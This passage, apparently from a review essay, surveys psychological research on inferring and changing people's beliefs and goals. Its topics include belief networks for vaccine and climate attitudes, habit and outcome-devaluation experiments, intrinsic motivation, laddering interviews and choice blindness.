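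Schotsch and Powell studied beliefs about climate change more directly. They drew the arrows themselves and asked 400 people for the probabilities. For example, participants estimated how likely the world was to warm by more than 1.5 degrees by 2040 if emissions fell to near zero, and if they didn't. Suppose a woman gives emissions a 20% chance of falling that far, and puts the chance of such warming at 40% if they do and 80% if they don't. To be consistent, she should give warming an overall probability of 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 72%.

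People came fairly close to this standard. The probabilities they gave directly correlated with those implied by their other answers at 0.65 to 0.86 across events. Republicans were about as consistent as Democrats, although they thought warming had weaker effects on sea level, drought and storms. Political affiliation alone explained 28.8% of the variation in participants' views on climate policy, and adding their probabilities raised this to 37.9%.

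The next day, 252 participants returned, and some of them watched a three-minute video about how greenhouse gases warm the planet. Viewers scored 1.27 standard deviations higher than the others on a quiz about this mechanism, but they did not change their estimates of how much emissions affect warming. Their support for climate policies rose slightly, though apparently not because of any change in the causal beliefs that the video was supposed to strengthen. A researcher who measured only quiz scores and policy support would probably have concluded that understanding the mechanism had changed people's minds.

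### Predicting who will change

A network can also have links without any direction. Dalege and van der Does (2022), in *Using a cognitive network model of moral and social beliefs*, borrowed such a model from physics, where it describes particles that tend to line up with their neighbours. Their aim was to predict who would change, using the discomfort, or *dissonance*, that people feel when their beliefs conflict. The dissonance of a belief *i* is:

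Hᵢ = the sum of ωᵢⱼ × |bᵢ − bⱼ| over all other beliefs j

Here bᵢ and bⱼ are a person's ratings of the two beliefs, and ωᵢⱼ is the strength of the tie between them. Suppose a man gives 3 out of 7 to "vaccines are good for children", 7 to "doctors think vaccines are safe" and 2 to "my family thinks vaccines are safe". If the first belief's tie to the doctors' view is 0.3 and its tie to the family's is 0.1, its dissonance is 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.3. Raising his rating of that belief from 3 to 6 would reduce the dissonance to 0.7.

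The probability that he makes this change is 1 / (1 + e^(βΔH)), where ΔH is the change in dissonance, here −0.6. The factor β is the *interdependence* of the network, which Dalege and van der Does interpret as how much attention he pays to his beliefs. The probability is 50% when β is 0, 65% when β is 1, and 86% when β is 3. But he could also reduce the dissonance by deciding that doctors are less sure than he had thought, so the model predicts that he will change something, but not that he will come to favour vaccines.

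The researchers tested this on 979 Americans who had some doubts about either childhood vaccines or genetically modified food. Participants rated their beliefs four times over about a month, and most read a message about safety during the second session. People with more dissonance changed their average view more, with a correlation of 0.24 during that session and 0.13 over the following ten days or so. Giving every tie the same strength made most of the predictions less accurate, so the structure of the network contributed to their accuracy.

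Participants who read messages about vaccine safety changed no more than those who read nothing, and dissonance predicted change equally well in both groups. Overall, 38% of participants moved away from the scientific consensus. People who started out negative about vaccines became more negative if their dissonance was high, so they seem to have resolved their conflicting beliefs in favour of the view they already leaned towards.

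Careless answering might explain part of these results. Someone who answers at random gives conflicting answers, which look like dissonance, and different answers next time, which look like change. But random answers should drift towards the middle of the scale, so carelessness would not explain why people with negative attitudes and high dissonance became more negative. In a 2021 preprint of the study, Dalege and van der Does also reported that, for many participants, estimated dissonance was related to how uncomfortable they said they felt. Still, a correlation of 0.24 leaves about 94% of the variation in change unexplained.

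### Whose network is it?

Powell and colleagues learned the arrows in their network from differences between people, but they wanted to predict changes within a person. Differences between people may not show how any one person would change. Suppose half of all parents decide about vaccines based only on danger, and the other half based only on disease severity. A network for the whole group would have two arrows of medium strength leading to intention, though each parent's intention depends on only one of the two beliefs. The network would correctly predict the average effect of a message about danger, but it would underestimate the effect on parents who decide based on danger and wrongly predict an effect on the others.

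A network can therefore make accurate predictions about groups without describing any individual in them. This may not matter to a health agency writing one leaflet for everyone, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what a particular woman values and why.

Dalege and van der Does reduced the problem by removing each person's average from the data, so that the ties in their network reflect beliefs that rise and fall together within people. They still had to assume that everyone shares the same ties, and recommend estimating a separate network for each person in future. Schotsch and Powell came closer to this by asking each participant for her own probabilities. A weakness of their method is that people who answer many related questions in one sitting may make their answers agree. Participants also had trouble giving consistent probabilities for an event and its opposite.

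A group's network may also go out of date. *Attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines may have “spilled over” to other, unrelated vaccines* compared American surveys from before and after the start of the pandemic. Liberals had become more favourable to older vaccines, including MMR, and conservatives had become less favourable. The 2018 network did not include political identity, so it could not have predicted that the two groups would move in opposite directions.

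### Persuasive changes and true ones

When a researcher uses a network to choose a message, the calculation includes how much each belief affects intention but not whether the belief is true. For example, the idea that a baby's immune system has a limited capacity makes vaccines seem more of a strain, but it also makes diseases seem more severe. A campaigner who cared only about vaccination rates would therefore have little reason to correct it. If it did more to raise the perceived severity of disease than to put people off vaccines, she would have a reason to spread it. An opponent of vaccination could use the same network to find the most damaging rumour.

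True information can also mislead. Horne and colleagues wanted to convince parents that an unvaccinated child has a high chance of catching these diseases. The United States had 644 measles cases in 2014. Even if all of them had been among only a million unvaccinated children, each child's risk that year would have been about 1 in 1,550. The risk was that low largely because most other children were vaccinated, and it can climb quickly in a community where many are not. A photograph of a sick child doesn't show any of this, and the trial measured whether people's attitudes improved, not whether their risk estimates became more accurate.

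Sinclair, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized feedback about immunity corrects risk misestimation and motivates vaccination*, gave people feedback about their own immunity. Correcting their beliefs made them more inclined to get vaccinated, and the new beliefs lasted at least two months. Participants also reported getting vaccinated at 2 to 14 times the national rate, but people who stay in a vaccine study for two months may have been keener on vaccination from the start.

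A researcher could build the same requirement into a belief network. Before simulating messages, she would compare the average answer on each belief with the best available evidence, and consider only changes that bring people closer to that evidence. For COVID vaccines, this would rule out telling parents that a vaccinated child can't catch the disease, even if that message worked well. Weisman and Gibson recommend admitting that vaccinated people can still become infected and explaining that the vaccine also makes infections milder.

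## When means keep their value after the end is gone

Suppose flu dies out, and the woman who wanted a vaccination only to avoid flu books one the next October all the same. A belief network would predict that she stays at home, because her reason for going has disappeared. Her behaviour has at least three possible explanations:

- *Outdated value*: she relies on a stored sense that vaccination is good for her and has not yet corrected it.
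- *Second end*: vaccination also gets her something else she wants, such as her mother's approval.
- *New end*: she has come to want vaccination for itself, so its *r(o)* in the formula for the value of a means is now above zero.

All three look alike on the day of the appointment, but they lead to different predictions about what she will do later.

| What happens next | Outdated value | Second end | New end |
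|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks about why she goes | She finds no reason and cancels | She names the other end and goes | She has no further reason to give, but goes |
| She goes for several more winters | Her interest fades | Her interest lasts while her mother approves | Her interest lasts |
| Her mother stops caring about it | No immediate change | She stops going | She keeps going |

The first row is based on the assumptions that thinking makes her work out the value from scratch and that she knows her own reasons. The second row is based on the fact that stored values change only with direct experience, as *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* explains.

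It may take a long time to tell an outdated value from a new end through experience. In the earlier example, the stored value of a useless vaccination fell from 10 to 8 after one winter and would take ten winters to reach about 1. If she has come to value each visit at 4 for its own sake, the stored value falls to 8.8 after one winter at the same learning rate and eventually levels off near 4. Her interest drops in both cases, so a researcher who watched for only a winter or two could easily mistake one for the other.

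### Working for points

A well-known set of experiments seems to show people pursuing a means at the expense of the end. *Medium maximization* (Hsee, Zhang and colleagues, 2003) studied what it calls a medium, a token such as points or money that people earn through effort and can trade for something they want. In one experiment, students chose between working six minutes for a gallon of vanilla ice cream and working seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio. A second group chose between working six minutes for 60 points and working seven minutes for 100 points. They could trade 50 to 99 points for the vanilla or 100 points for the pistachio.

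The points did not change how much work earned which ice cream. But according to *Medium maximization*, AcaWiki's online summary of the paper, about three quarters of the first group chose the short task and vanilla, while more than half of the second group chose the long task and pistachio.

Giving the points a small value of their own reproduces this reversal. Suppose a student values vanilla at 10, pistachio at 9, and each minute of work at −1. The short task is then worth 4 to her and the long one 2. If each point adds 0.06, the short task is worth 7.6 and the long one 8, so she works longer for an ice cream she likes less. An observer who knew her tastes might conclude that she values points for themselves.

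Hsee and colleagues explain the choice differently. They argue that the medium creates an illusion of advantage, because 100 points look much better than 60 even when the reward they buy is not much better. It can also create an illusion of certainty, as when a task earns a fixed number of points but what the points will buy depends on chance. A third illusion makes returns look steady, so someone who earns ten points an hour may feel that the tenth hour is as useful as the first, although she already has more ice cream than she can eat. Spiller and Ariely (2020) similarly describe this work as evidence that people focus on a medium beyond what it will let them consume.

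On this account the student has misjudged a means, and she might change her mind if someone asked her which ice cream she would rather have. Past experience could make the mistake more likely, since a higher score usually earns something better. Park's *How Desirable is the Medium* describes related work on loyalty schemes by van Osselaer and colleagues. Some schemes gave 200 points for each of three purchases, while others gave 100, then 200, then 300. The total was the same, so buyers had no reason to care about the order, yet the points still influenced their choices. Van Osselaer and colleagues attributed this to simple associations based on the points currently on offer rather than the eventual total.

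The ice cream experiment doesn't show what happens when the end is gone, because students could exchange points for ice cream throughout. To find out whether points had become an end, an experimenter would have to cancel the exchange and see whether students still worked the extra minute for 100 points. Park notes that a neutral signal linked to a reward can go on influencing behaviour after the reward is taken away. Students would also keep working if they hadn't yet updated the value they gave to points, so the experimenter would need to watch whether their interest faded.

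### Making an outcome worthless

Researchers who study habits use a procedure of this kind, called *outcome devaluation*. It has three steps:

1. *Training.* An animal or person learns an action that produces an outcome, such as pressing a lever for food.
2. *Devaluation.* The researcher makes the outcome unattractive, for instance by letting the animal eat its fill.
3. *Test.* The animal can perform the action again, but the researcher no longer delivers the outcome.

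Researchers withhold the food during the test because an animal that received it could learn directly that pressing the lever now leads to something unwanted. Without the food, the animal has to combine what it knows about the lever with how it now feels about the food. Rats that no longer want the food press less after moderate training but keep pressing after extensive training. Researchers take this continued pressing as a sign of habit.

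Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, applied this procedure to people. They had 32 hungry volunteers press buttons for chocolates and corn chips to eat afterwards. A picture on the screen showed which food was available and which button to press, and people could press as often as they liked. Half trained for two eight-minute sessions on one day, and the other half for twelve sessions over three days. Each person then ate one of the two foods until it was no longer pleasant and returned for a three-minute test.

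People trained for one day pressed more slowly for the food they had eaten. People trained for three days pressed for it about as readily as for the other food, although their liking for it had dropped just as much. An outdated value for pressing would explain this. Some people may have had a second end, such as saving snacks for later or doing what the experimenter seemed to want, but both groups could have had those ends, so they don't easily explain the difference. It is also hard to believe that three days of pressing buttons in a brain scanner made people enjoy pressing them for its own sake.

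The scans showed that the right posterior putamen, a brain region, responded more and more strongly over the three days when a picture appeared. In rats, a corresponding region supports habits. But the researchers kept the test brief because people eventually realise that no food is coming. This left too little usable brain data to link the response to pressing for unwanted food, and too little time to see whether the pressing would have faded with experience.

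### Five failures to produce a habit

Nine years later this was still the only published demonstration that extensive training makes people's behaviour habitual. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failed attempts to produce the same effect.

In two of the experiments, people learned to avoid something unpleasant. In one, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal whenever a signal warned of an electric shock to the wrist. Some had two practice trials with each signal and others had 33. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the students that it would receive no more shocks. The other experiment used a loud noise instead of shocks. Longer training did not make people more likely to keep avoiding a threat that had been removed.

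In the third experiment, 43 people practiced responding to some pictures for one day and to others for three, and were then told that some of the outcomes were now worthless. They responded much more often for outcomes that were still valuable, and the extra training made no detectable difference.

The last two experiments repeated the study by Tricomi and colleagues, one in New York with 64 people and one in Amsterdam with 51. In New York, the one-day group pressed about 1,900 times on average during training and the three-day group about 8,600 times. In the test, both groups sped up for the food they still wanted and slowed down for the food they no longer wanted. The difference between these two changes was 0.66 presses per second after one day of training and 0.84 after three. If three days of training had created a habit, the difference should have been smaller in that group. The data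 were about four times as likely if the length of training made no difference to how people treated the two foods than if it did.

The New York team repeated the instructions every day, including a line saying that people who did not want more of a food could stop pressing. In the original study, people heard the instructions only on the first day. The reminder may have prompted the three-day group to reflect, and reflection should end behaviour that depends on an outdated value. The absence of a scanner may also have mattered. Chance could also be the explanation, because the original study had only about 16 people in each group.

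Four other laboratories later ran a joint preregistered experiment and also found no statistical evidence that more training made people's behavior more habitual overall.

People with compulsive disorders often do badly on devaluation tests, which researchers had taken as a sign of unusually strong habits. De Wit and colleagues suggest that, if practice does not reliably create habits in these tasks, these people may instead have trouble using what they know about outcomes. Similarly, someone who keeps pursuing a useless means may have a strong stored value for it, or may be too tired or distracted to work out that it is useless.

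### Habits outside the laboratory

This evidence doesn't show that people lack habits, since a few days in a laboratory may be a poor substitute for years of repetition. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) discuss a professor who tries to enter his building through a door he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for renovations. When he notices his mistake, he walks to another door. His habit doesn't show that he values the closed door for itself, because he gave it up after a moment's thought.

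It isn't clear that the professor had stored a value for walking to the door. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences* describes two competing accounts of habit. In one, people rely on stored values, as when someone waiting in a queue takes out her phone because she has enjoyed using it in other queues. In the other, practice joins actions into a sequence that runs to the end once it has started. On this second account, the professor might walk towards the door simply because he has just crossed the car park. Wood and colleagues note that, in most modern accounts, the surroundings trigger a habit directly.

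The difference matters to an observer who infers values from behaviour. If the professor's walk to the door is part of a learned sequence, his behaviour at the door is evidence about his route, not about anything he values, even mistakenly. An observer could test this by seeing whether he still goes to the closed door when he arrives from an unfamiliar direction. A sequence learned in the car park should no longer carry him there, but a stored value for the door might still draw him to it. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* presents a task that measures learned sequences directly by making people respond quickly when a sequence and a current goal may call for different responses.

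Some apparent habits may also be choices. *Kicking the habit* (2018) reports tests showing that people knew about outcomes, and that this knowledge could have guided behaviour that looked habitual. It concludes that earlier work, some of it by de Wit, may have overestimated the evidence for human habits. To call an action habitual, a researcher has to show that someone thinking about the outcome would have acted differently.

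### Choosing a goal by habit and the route by planning

The professor's habit was easy to spot because he walked to a closed door. Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris reported in 2015 that people can also choose a goal by habit and then plan how to reach it. Someone who does this may act intelligently at every step while pursuing a goal she would not choose if she thought about it.

Suppose the woman with the October appointment finds the road to the clinic closed. She looks at a map, changes buses and arrives on time. Her detour shows that she is trying to reach the clinic and knows how the buses run, but not that she has considered whether the visit is still worthwhile. She may have picked "get vaccinated" as this week's goal because it has worked out well every October, and thought only about how to get there.

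The possibility that goals themselves can be habitual weakens a common test, which takes flexible behaviour as a sign that someone values her goal and rigid behaviour as a sign of habit. A researcher therefore has to test each level of the hierarchy separately. For example, if a woman is on her way to a clinic to be vaccinated, blocking the road tests whether she is planning her route. To test whether she chose the clinic for a reason, the researcher would have to change what the vaccination does for her and see whether she drops the goal.

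It also suggests why reflection could fail to correct an outdated value. If someone asks her why she changed buses, she can truthfully answer that she wanted to reach the clinic on time. Only a question about the clinic visit itself would reveal that the visit no longer has a purpose.

### When an activity and its goal merge

So far the evidence has mostly fitted outdated values. A theory by Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018), in *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, concerns how an activity could become an end. They define intrinsic motivation as *means-ends fusion*, in which a person no longer perceives the activity and its goal as separate. Fusion is a matter of degree, and the theory gives four causes of it:

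- the activity and the goal have often occurred together;
- the activity serves only that goal, and nothing else serves it;
- the two seem similar;
- the goal follows the activity immediately.

The timing of the reward would explain why exercise that feels energizing at once is easier to enjoy than exercise that pays off in a year. In *The structure of intrinsic motivation*, Fishbach and Woolley add that the content of a goal does not determine whether pursuing it is intrinsically motivated. Curiosity is a typical intrinsic motive, but a traveller who gets vaccinated before exploring a foreign country does not experience the injection as part of the adventure. A gambler, however, may find the pursuit of money exciting in itself.

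Several kinds of evidence support the theory. Fishbach and Woolley cite Melnikoff and colleagues, who found that a tile game became more absorbing when clicking was more strongly connected to winning a bonus. They also describe pigeons that became visibly excited while pecking for food, as if some of their excitement about the food had transferred to the pecking.

In these examples, however, the bonus and the food were still available. A person can enjoy an activity because of its results and lose all interest when the results stop. If the gambler stopped pulling the lever once he learned that the machine could never pay out again, then he had found pulling it exciting but had never valued it as an end, that is, apart from its results. Most measures of fusion are based on how people feel during an activity, so they cannot distinguish this gambler from someone who would keep pulling the lever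 with no chance of a payout.

A better measure is the *free-choice* test, in which researchers tell people that the session is over and watch whether they continue anyway. In Woolley and Fishbach's version, people who had already been paid could leave or finish what they were doing, such as reading a story or finding the last difference between two pictures. Pay cannot explain why someone stays, but that person may just want to find out how the story ends and have no wish to start another. Letting people choose between finishing the old story and starting a new one would help separate an interest in reading from an interest in that ending.

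### Allport's functional autonomy

In 1937 the American psychologist Gordon Allport made the stronger claim that a motive can grow out of an earlier one and then continue without any support from it. He called this *functional autonomy*. One of his examples was a workman who keeps doing careful work even though his security and other people's praise no longer depend on it. The workman may have learned his standards to earn a living, but in Allport's view that is no longer why he keeps to them.

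The example shows how hard it is to rule out a second end. The workman may want to respect himself, or to avoid the discomfort of looking at a crooked joint. If a critic can always suggest another hidden end, no observation could show that careful work has become an end for him. It helps to treat the satisfaction of doing the work as part of the work's own worth, *r(o)*, and to count something as a second end only if he could, at least in principle, get it another way. A researcher can then test particular candidates. If the workman wants to respect himself as a craftsman, he might relax his standards at work once he has a demanding hobby at home.

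Fusion and functional autonomy also predict different behavior from the woman at the clinic. If vaccination has merged in her mind with feeling safe, she should lose interest as that feeling fades, but if it has become autonomous, she should still want it even when it doesn't make her feel any safer. Repetition could produce fusion, autonomy or a stored value, so knowing how many times she has been vaccinated does little to distinguish them.

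### Rewarding something people already enjoy

The opposite can also happen, when something people enjoy for itself becomes more like a means. In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett told young children who liked drawing that they could earn a "Good Player Award", with a gold star and a red ribbon, by drawing. When the award was no longer on offer, these children spent less time drawing than others did. Children who had received the same award as a surprise did not lose interest in this way, so drawing in order to get the award seems to have caused the loss. Psychologists call this the *overjustification effect*.

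The formula for the value of a means does not predict this result. Suppose a child values drawing at 10 for its own sake and the award adds 5. According to the formula, drawing is worth 15 while the award is available and 10 afterwards. Instead, the children behaved as if its value had fallen below 10.

Fishbach and Woolley explain this by the dilution effect, described earlier for tomatoes and mouthwash. Once drawing was also a way to win an award, the children associated it less strongly with expressing themselves. Fishbach and Woolley also cite similar results with food, where small children ate fewer carrots or crackers after hearing that these would help them read or count. But a simpler explanation for the food results is that a child may reasonably suspect that adults praise the benefits of a food when it doesn't taste very good.

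The children in the drawing experiment may have similarly inferred from the awards that drawing might be a chore. That belief could keep a child from drawing even if she would enjoy it as much as ever. If so, she should regain her interest after drawing a few times without an award, whereas a child who no longer liked drawing should not.

Evidence from adults suggests that, at least at work, people expect higher pay to reduce their enjoyment, and that their effort recovers after incentives reduce it. Woolley and Fishbach told online workers that their next task would pay more. These workers expected to enjoy the task less than workers who had no such offer, but they enjoyed it more. Goswami and Urminsky (2017) found that when incentives reduced people's effort, it soon returned to its earlier level. People seemed to treat the bonus as a sign that they had earned a rest.

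Extra reasons don't always weaken an existing one. Fishbach and Woolley describe a study of fire-fighters in which those who both enjoyed the work and wanted to help people signed up for more overtime than those with only one of these motives. Among cadets at West Point, the American military academy, by contrast, those who wanted both to develop themselves and to get a better job were less likely to graduate than those who wanted only to develop themselves. Neither study assigned motives at random, so the two groups of cadets may have differed in other ways. Fishbach and Woolley suggest that a reward does harm when it is unexpected and changes what the activity seems to be for, which a prize for drawing may do but a salary rarely does.

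### Staying with a goal when a better one appears

A person may also keep pursuing a goal that still has value after a better one becomes available. This is often reasonable because she has already made progress on the old goal, though it can look like attachment to it.

Suppose a woman has a goal worth 10 that takes ten steps, and the effort of each step counts as −1. A second goal, worth 15, takes the same effort, and she has time for only one. At the outset the second goal is better, with a net value of 5 against 0. But if it appears after she has taken eight steps towards the first, finishing has a net value of 10 − 2 = 8 and switching still has a net value of 5, so she should finish. If it appears after two steps, finishing has a net value of only 10 − 8 = 2, so she should switch. An observer therefore needs to know how many steps she has taken to judge whether she has persisted too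 long.

People seem to persist with goals for too long. In 2024 Eleanor Holton and colleagues reported experiments in which people built up progress towards a goal and repeatedly chose whether to continue or switch to an alternative. Many stuck with their goal when switching would have been better. While they pursued it, they became less sensitive to the value of the alternatives but remained sensitive to changes in their current goal. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, were less committed to their goals and did better at the task as a result.

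These findings point to attention, which fits the evidence Höchli and colleagues cited that commitment to one goal keeps others out of mind. A person whose attention has narrowed in this way may persist without having given her current goal any extra value, because she has not properly compared it with the alternative. If so, she should switch when someone sets out what each goal is worth and how much work remains. If she understands the comparison and still carries on, finishing what she started may have become an end for her, or she may have a second end, such as not having to admit that she chose badly. Letting her switch in private would remove at least part of that second reason.

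## What people can report about their own goals

Asking the woman at the clinic why she still gets vaccinated helps only if she knows her reasons and can bring them to mind. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to list everything they wanted from an important decision, then showed them a prepared list of about 30 possible objectives. On average, the students ticked more objectives they had left out than objectives they had listed themselves.

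In the first study, students who had all recently chosen a business school imagined making the choice again. They wrote down their objectives, ticked the ones on a prepared list that mattered to them, and marked which of these matched something they had written. The second study repeated this with managers on a weekend course, who ranked their top ten objectives about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of unaided. In the third, students looking for a summer internship had a week to think before they sent in their lists.

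| Decision | People analysed | Ticked and already listed | Ticked but missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business school | 62 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 56% |
| Business school, ranked a week later | 70 | 6.6 | 7.7 | 54% |
| Summer internship | 28 | 6.8 | 7.9 | 53% |

Many of the missed objectives were important. In the second study, 35% of people had left out the objective they later ranked first, and 79% had left out at least one of their top five. The internship seekers rated missed objectives at 6.8 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.4 for those they had listed. They gave only 2.9 to mentoring other employees, an objective the researchers had added to check that people weren't rating everything highly.

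Keeney found a similar gap when he interviewed 12 executives about what their new software company should aim for. On average, each executive named 36% of the 39 objectives on the group's combined list. The executives agreed that the full list represented the company's aims, but this is a weaker test than having each person tick the objectives that mattered to them.

### Missing ends or missing means?

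Bond and colleagues chose not to separate means from ends, since the same objective can be a means for one person and an end for another. This makes it hard to tell how much people had overlooked. The internship list included making networking contacts, improving one's résumé and becoming more attractive to employers. A student who had written only "get a good job" might tick all three, having missed three means but no end. Participants could match one broad objective to several items on the list, which should have caught some of these cases. Researchers would catch more by asking students whether they would still want the contacts if those did nothing for their job prospects.

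It is also unclear whether the missed objectives played no part in people's choices or only failed to come to mind when the researchers asked. Suppose a man turns down a better-paid internship to stay near his girlfriend, but lists only pay, training and interesting work as his objectives. A researcher who relied on his list would conclude that he cares less about pay, or more about training, than he does. Bond and colleagues warn that models of choice built on reported objectives will often be wrong in this way. They had no direct evidence that forgetting objectives leads to worse decisions.

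### Prompts that help

*Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) reports later experiments on ways to get fuller lists of objectives. In the largest experiment, 295 students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship and then received one of six prompts to add more.

| Prompt | Objectives added |
|---|---|
| Check whether you have missed any | 0.55 |
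| Most people miss over half, so think more deeply | 2.77 |
| The same, and add at least three | 3.08 |
| The same, and add at least six | 3.90 |
| The same, and add at least nine | 4.87 |
| The same, with four categories to consider | 3.56 |

People evidently had more to report but didn't look for it until they were told that their lists were probably incomplete. They rated the added objectives as highly as the original ones, but five of the six prompts had told them that the objectives people miss are just as important to them as those they list, so the ratings are weaker evidence than they seem. The 2008 studies did not include this statement.

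In an experiment with 158 students, those who saw four sample objectives missed 10.8 objectives on average, compared with 7.9 for those who saw none. Memory researchers have found that seeing part of a list can make the rest harder to recall, which may explain the difference.

When the researchers asked another group why they had missed so many objectives, about half blamed thinking too narrowly and about a third blamed thinking too little. The researchers also found that people named many objectives from one category and few from another, and took this as further evidence of narrow thinking. But they had ranked each person's categories by the number of objectives the person named from each, so chance alone would make the top category look favoured and the bottom one neglected.

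### Asking why, and then why again

A list of objectives doesn't show which are means to others. *Laddering* is an interview method designed to find these links. It is based on marketing researcher Jonathan Gutman's 1982 means-end theory, in which people choose products for their attributes, care about the attributes because of their consequences, and care about the consequences because of their personal values. These three levels roughly parallel concrete, intermediate and abstract goals. Reynolds and Gutman (1988), in *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation*, explain how an interviewer moves from one level to the next by repeatedly asking, "Why is that important to you?"

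In one of their interviews, a man said he liked a wine cooler, a light wine-based drink, after work because of its full-bodied taste. Asked why this mattered, he said that he just enjoyed it. The interviewer then asked what he would drink otherwise. He said light beer, but added that he found it hard to stop drinking beer, whereas coolers filled him up. If he kept drinking he fell asleep early and missed the chance to talk to his wife once the children were in bed. The researchers summarised his answers as a ladder, here from bottom to top:

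1. full-bodied taste, less alcohol (attribute)
2. filling and easy to stop drinking (attribute)
3. drinks less alcohol (consequence)
4. doesn't fall asleep (consequence)
5. can talk to his wife (consequence)
6. good family life (value)

Nobody could have guessed this means-ends chain from seeing him buy the drink. But the method treats "I just enjoy it" as an obstacle to get past, when he may already have named an end. Hume's man who hates pain can't give a further reason either. The ladder explains why he prefers coolers to beer, but it doesn't include the pleasure of the drink, which he mentioned first, as something he wants for its own sake.

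Some techniques for getting past such answers are riskier. Another person drank coolers at a friend's parties only because the friend served them. When the interviewer asked why the friend served them, the person guessed that people wanted to impress others, probably for their self-esteem. The researchers recorded this as a ladder from "expensive" to "self-esteem", although the person had been speculating about someone else.

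### From many ladders to one map

To combine the interviews, researchers give similar answers the same code. They then count how often each code leads to each of the others, directly or through other steps. They draw only the links that reach a minimum count, typically three to five for a sample of 50 or 60 people.

Reynolds and Gutman illustrate this with 67 invented ladders, mapping only links that occur at least four times. Four ladders go directly from "crisp" to "refreshing", ten from "refreshing" to "thirst-quenching", 14 from "thirst-quenching" to "reward", 11 from "reward" to "impress others", and nine from "impress others" to "self-esteem". The map therefore shows a path from "crisp" to "self-esteem", but none of the 67 ladders contains both, so the beginning and end of the path come from different people.

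Reynolds and Gutman acknowledge that a chain on the map may not match anyone's ladder, and advise checking the indirect links as well. A belief network estimated from a whole population has the same weakness.

They also recommend having several people code the answers, to check that the coders sort them consistently. Testing whether the ladders themselves are stable would require interviewing the same people again, preferably with a different interviewer, to see whether they gave the same links.

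### Does the order come from the questions?

An interviewer who always asks "why" only asks about links from means to ends, and so misses links in the other direction. If a student says that personal development matters because it makes her feel fine, she isn't asked whether feeling fine also helps her develop. In *Means-End Relations*, Van Rekom and Wierenga (2002) asked about both directions. They interviewed 20 Dutch students about choosing an employer and picked the 11 goals that the students had most often named as ends. Another 136 students then judged, for every pair of these goals, whether each helped achieve the other.

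If the goals formed a strict hierarchy, students who accepted a link in one direction should have rejected its reverse. Instead, the odds of accepting a link were on average about three times higher when the student had also accepted the reverse. The analysis controlled for how often each student said yes and how many links each goal received. Among the students, 56% leaned towards two-way links and 36% towards one-way links. A second study, of 146 employees at a software company, also found an overall tendency towards two-way links.

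Phillips and Reynolds (2009), in *A hard look at hard laddering*, asked whether results that conflict with a hierarchy arise because structured "hard" methods break the assumptions of laddering. Reynolds helped develop laddering, so he had a stake in the answer. A questionnaire may well encourage people to accept links they would never have mentioned. But an ordinary laddering interview cannot determine whether this explains the conflicting results, because it gives people no natural opportunity to report a link in both directions.

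The two-way links are less damaging to the distinction between means and ends than they first appear. Feeling fine can help someone develop, and developing can make her feel fine, so she may be right to believe in both causal links. But she can believe this without valuing each for the sake of the other. If she wanted neither for itself, and the two led to nothing else she wanted, the fact that each causes the other would give her no reason to want either. The 11 goals were also all fairly abstract. If the list had included a concrete goal, such as getting a company car, few students would have said that feeling fine was a means to it.

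Van Rekom and Wierenga also tested Höchli and colleagues' claim that higher-level goals matter more to people. Among these 11 goals, a goal's height on the laddering map had almost no correlation with its rated importance (−0.09), while its total number of links correlated with importance at 0.74. Eleven goals is a very small sample, and choosing those most often named as ends left out most of the lower levels. Still, the result is a reason not to infer a goal's importance from its position on a map.

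### When people describe the how instead of the why

A person may also report different levels of the hierarchy at different moments. In the 1980s the psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner proposed that people can identify any act by how they do it or why. Someone locking a door may think of it as turning a key or as securing the house. Vallacher and Wegner argued that people generally prefer to think about why they are doing something, but switch to thinking about how when it becomes difficult.

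In a 1984 experiment, people drank coffee from either an ordinary cup or an awkwardly heavy one. People with the heavy cup were more likely to describe what they were doing as movements, such as lifting the cup. They were also more easily influenced by a questionnaire hinting that they drank coffee to seek stimulation or to avoid it.

A learner driver who says she is "changing gear" may have the same goal as an experienced driver who says she is "visiting my mother", so a researcher should not conclude that the learner has no higher goal. When asking about that goal, the researcher should avoid suggesting an answer, because someone absorbed in the details of an action may accept whatever reason they are offered.

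### Reasons for choices people did not make

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found that people will explain choices they never made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the rejected photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. In the other cases, they explained why they preferred the face in front of them, sometimes citing features, such as earrings, that their original choice lacked. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

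The faces were often similar and the choice had no consequences, so people may have had only weak preferences. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested moral opinions, which are closer to values. They asked 160 people how far they agreed with various moral statements, then secretly reversed the meaning of two of the statements. When participants read their answers back, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own, and many argued for it.

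These experiments show that a person can give a fluent, sincere reason that played no part in the choice, though they don't show that people usually do this. People's explanations for swapped faces differed little from those for faces they had really chosen, so an interviewer can't easily tell a true account from an invented one by listening. Even Reynolds and Gutman, who developed laddering, report that people are poor at recognising which of their own ways of comparing brands best fits their preferences.

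### Do stated reasons predict later choices?

What people say about their plans predicts what they do. In 2006 Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. An average change of 0.66 standard deviations in intention led to a change of 0.36 in behaviour. But an intention is not a reason, so the man with the wine cooler could correctly predict what he will drink tomorrow and still be wrong about why.

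Reasons can also predict later choices because giving them changes people's minds. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) secretly reversed some of the answers participants gave about political issues. Participants who accepted the false answers shifted their views towards them, and the shift was still present a week later. It was considerably larger among those also asked to argue for the position. An observer who heard their arguments could have predicted their later answers, although the arguments did not reflect their original views.

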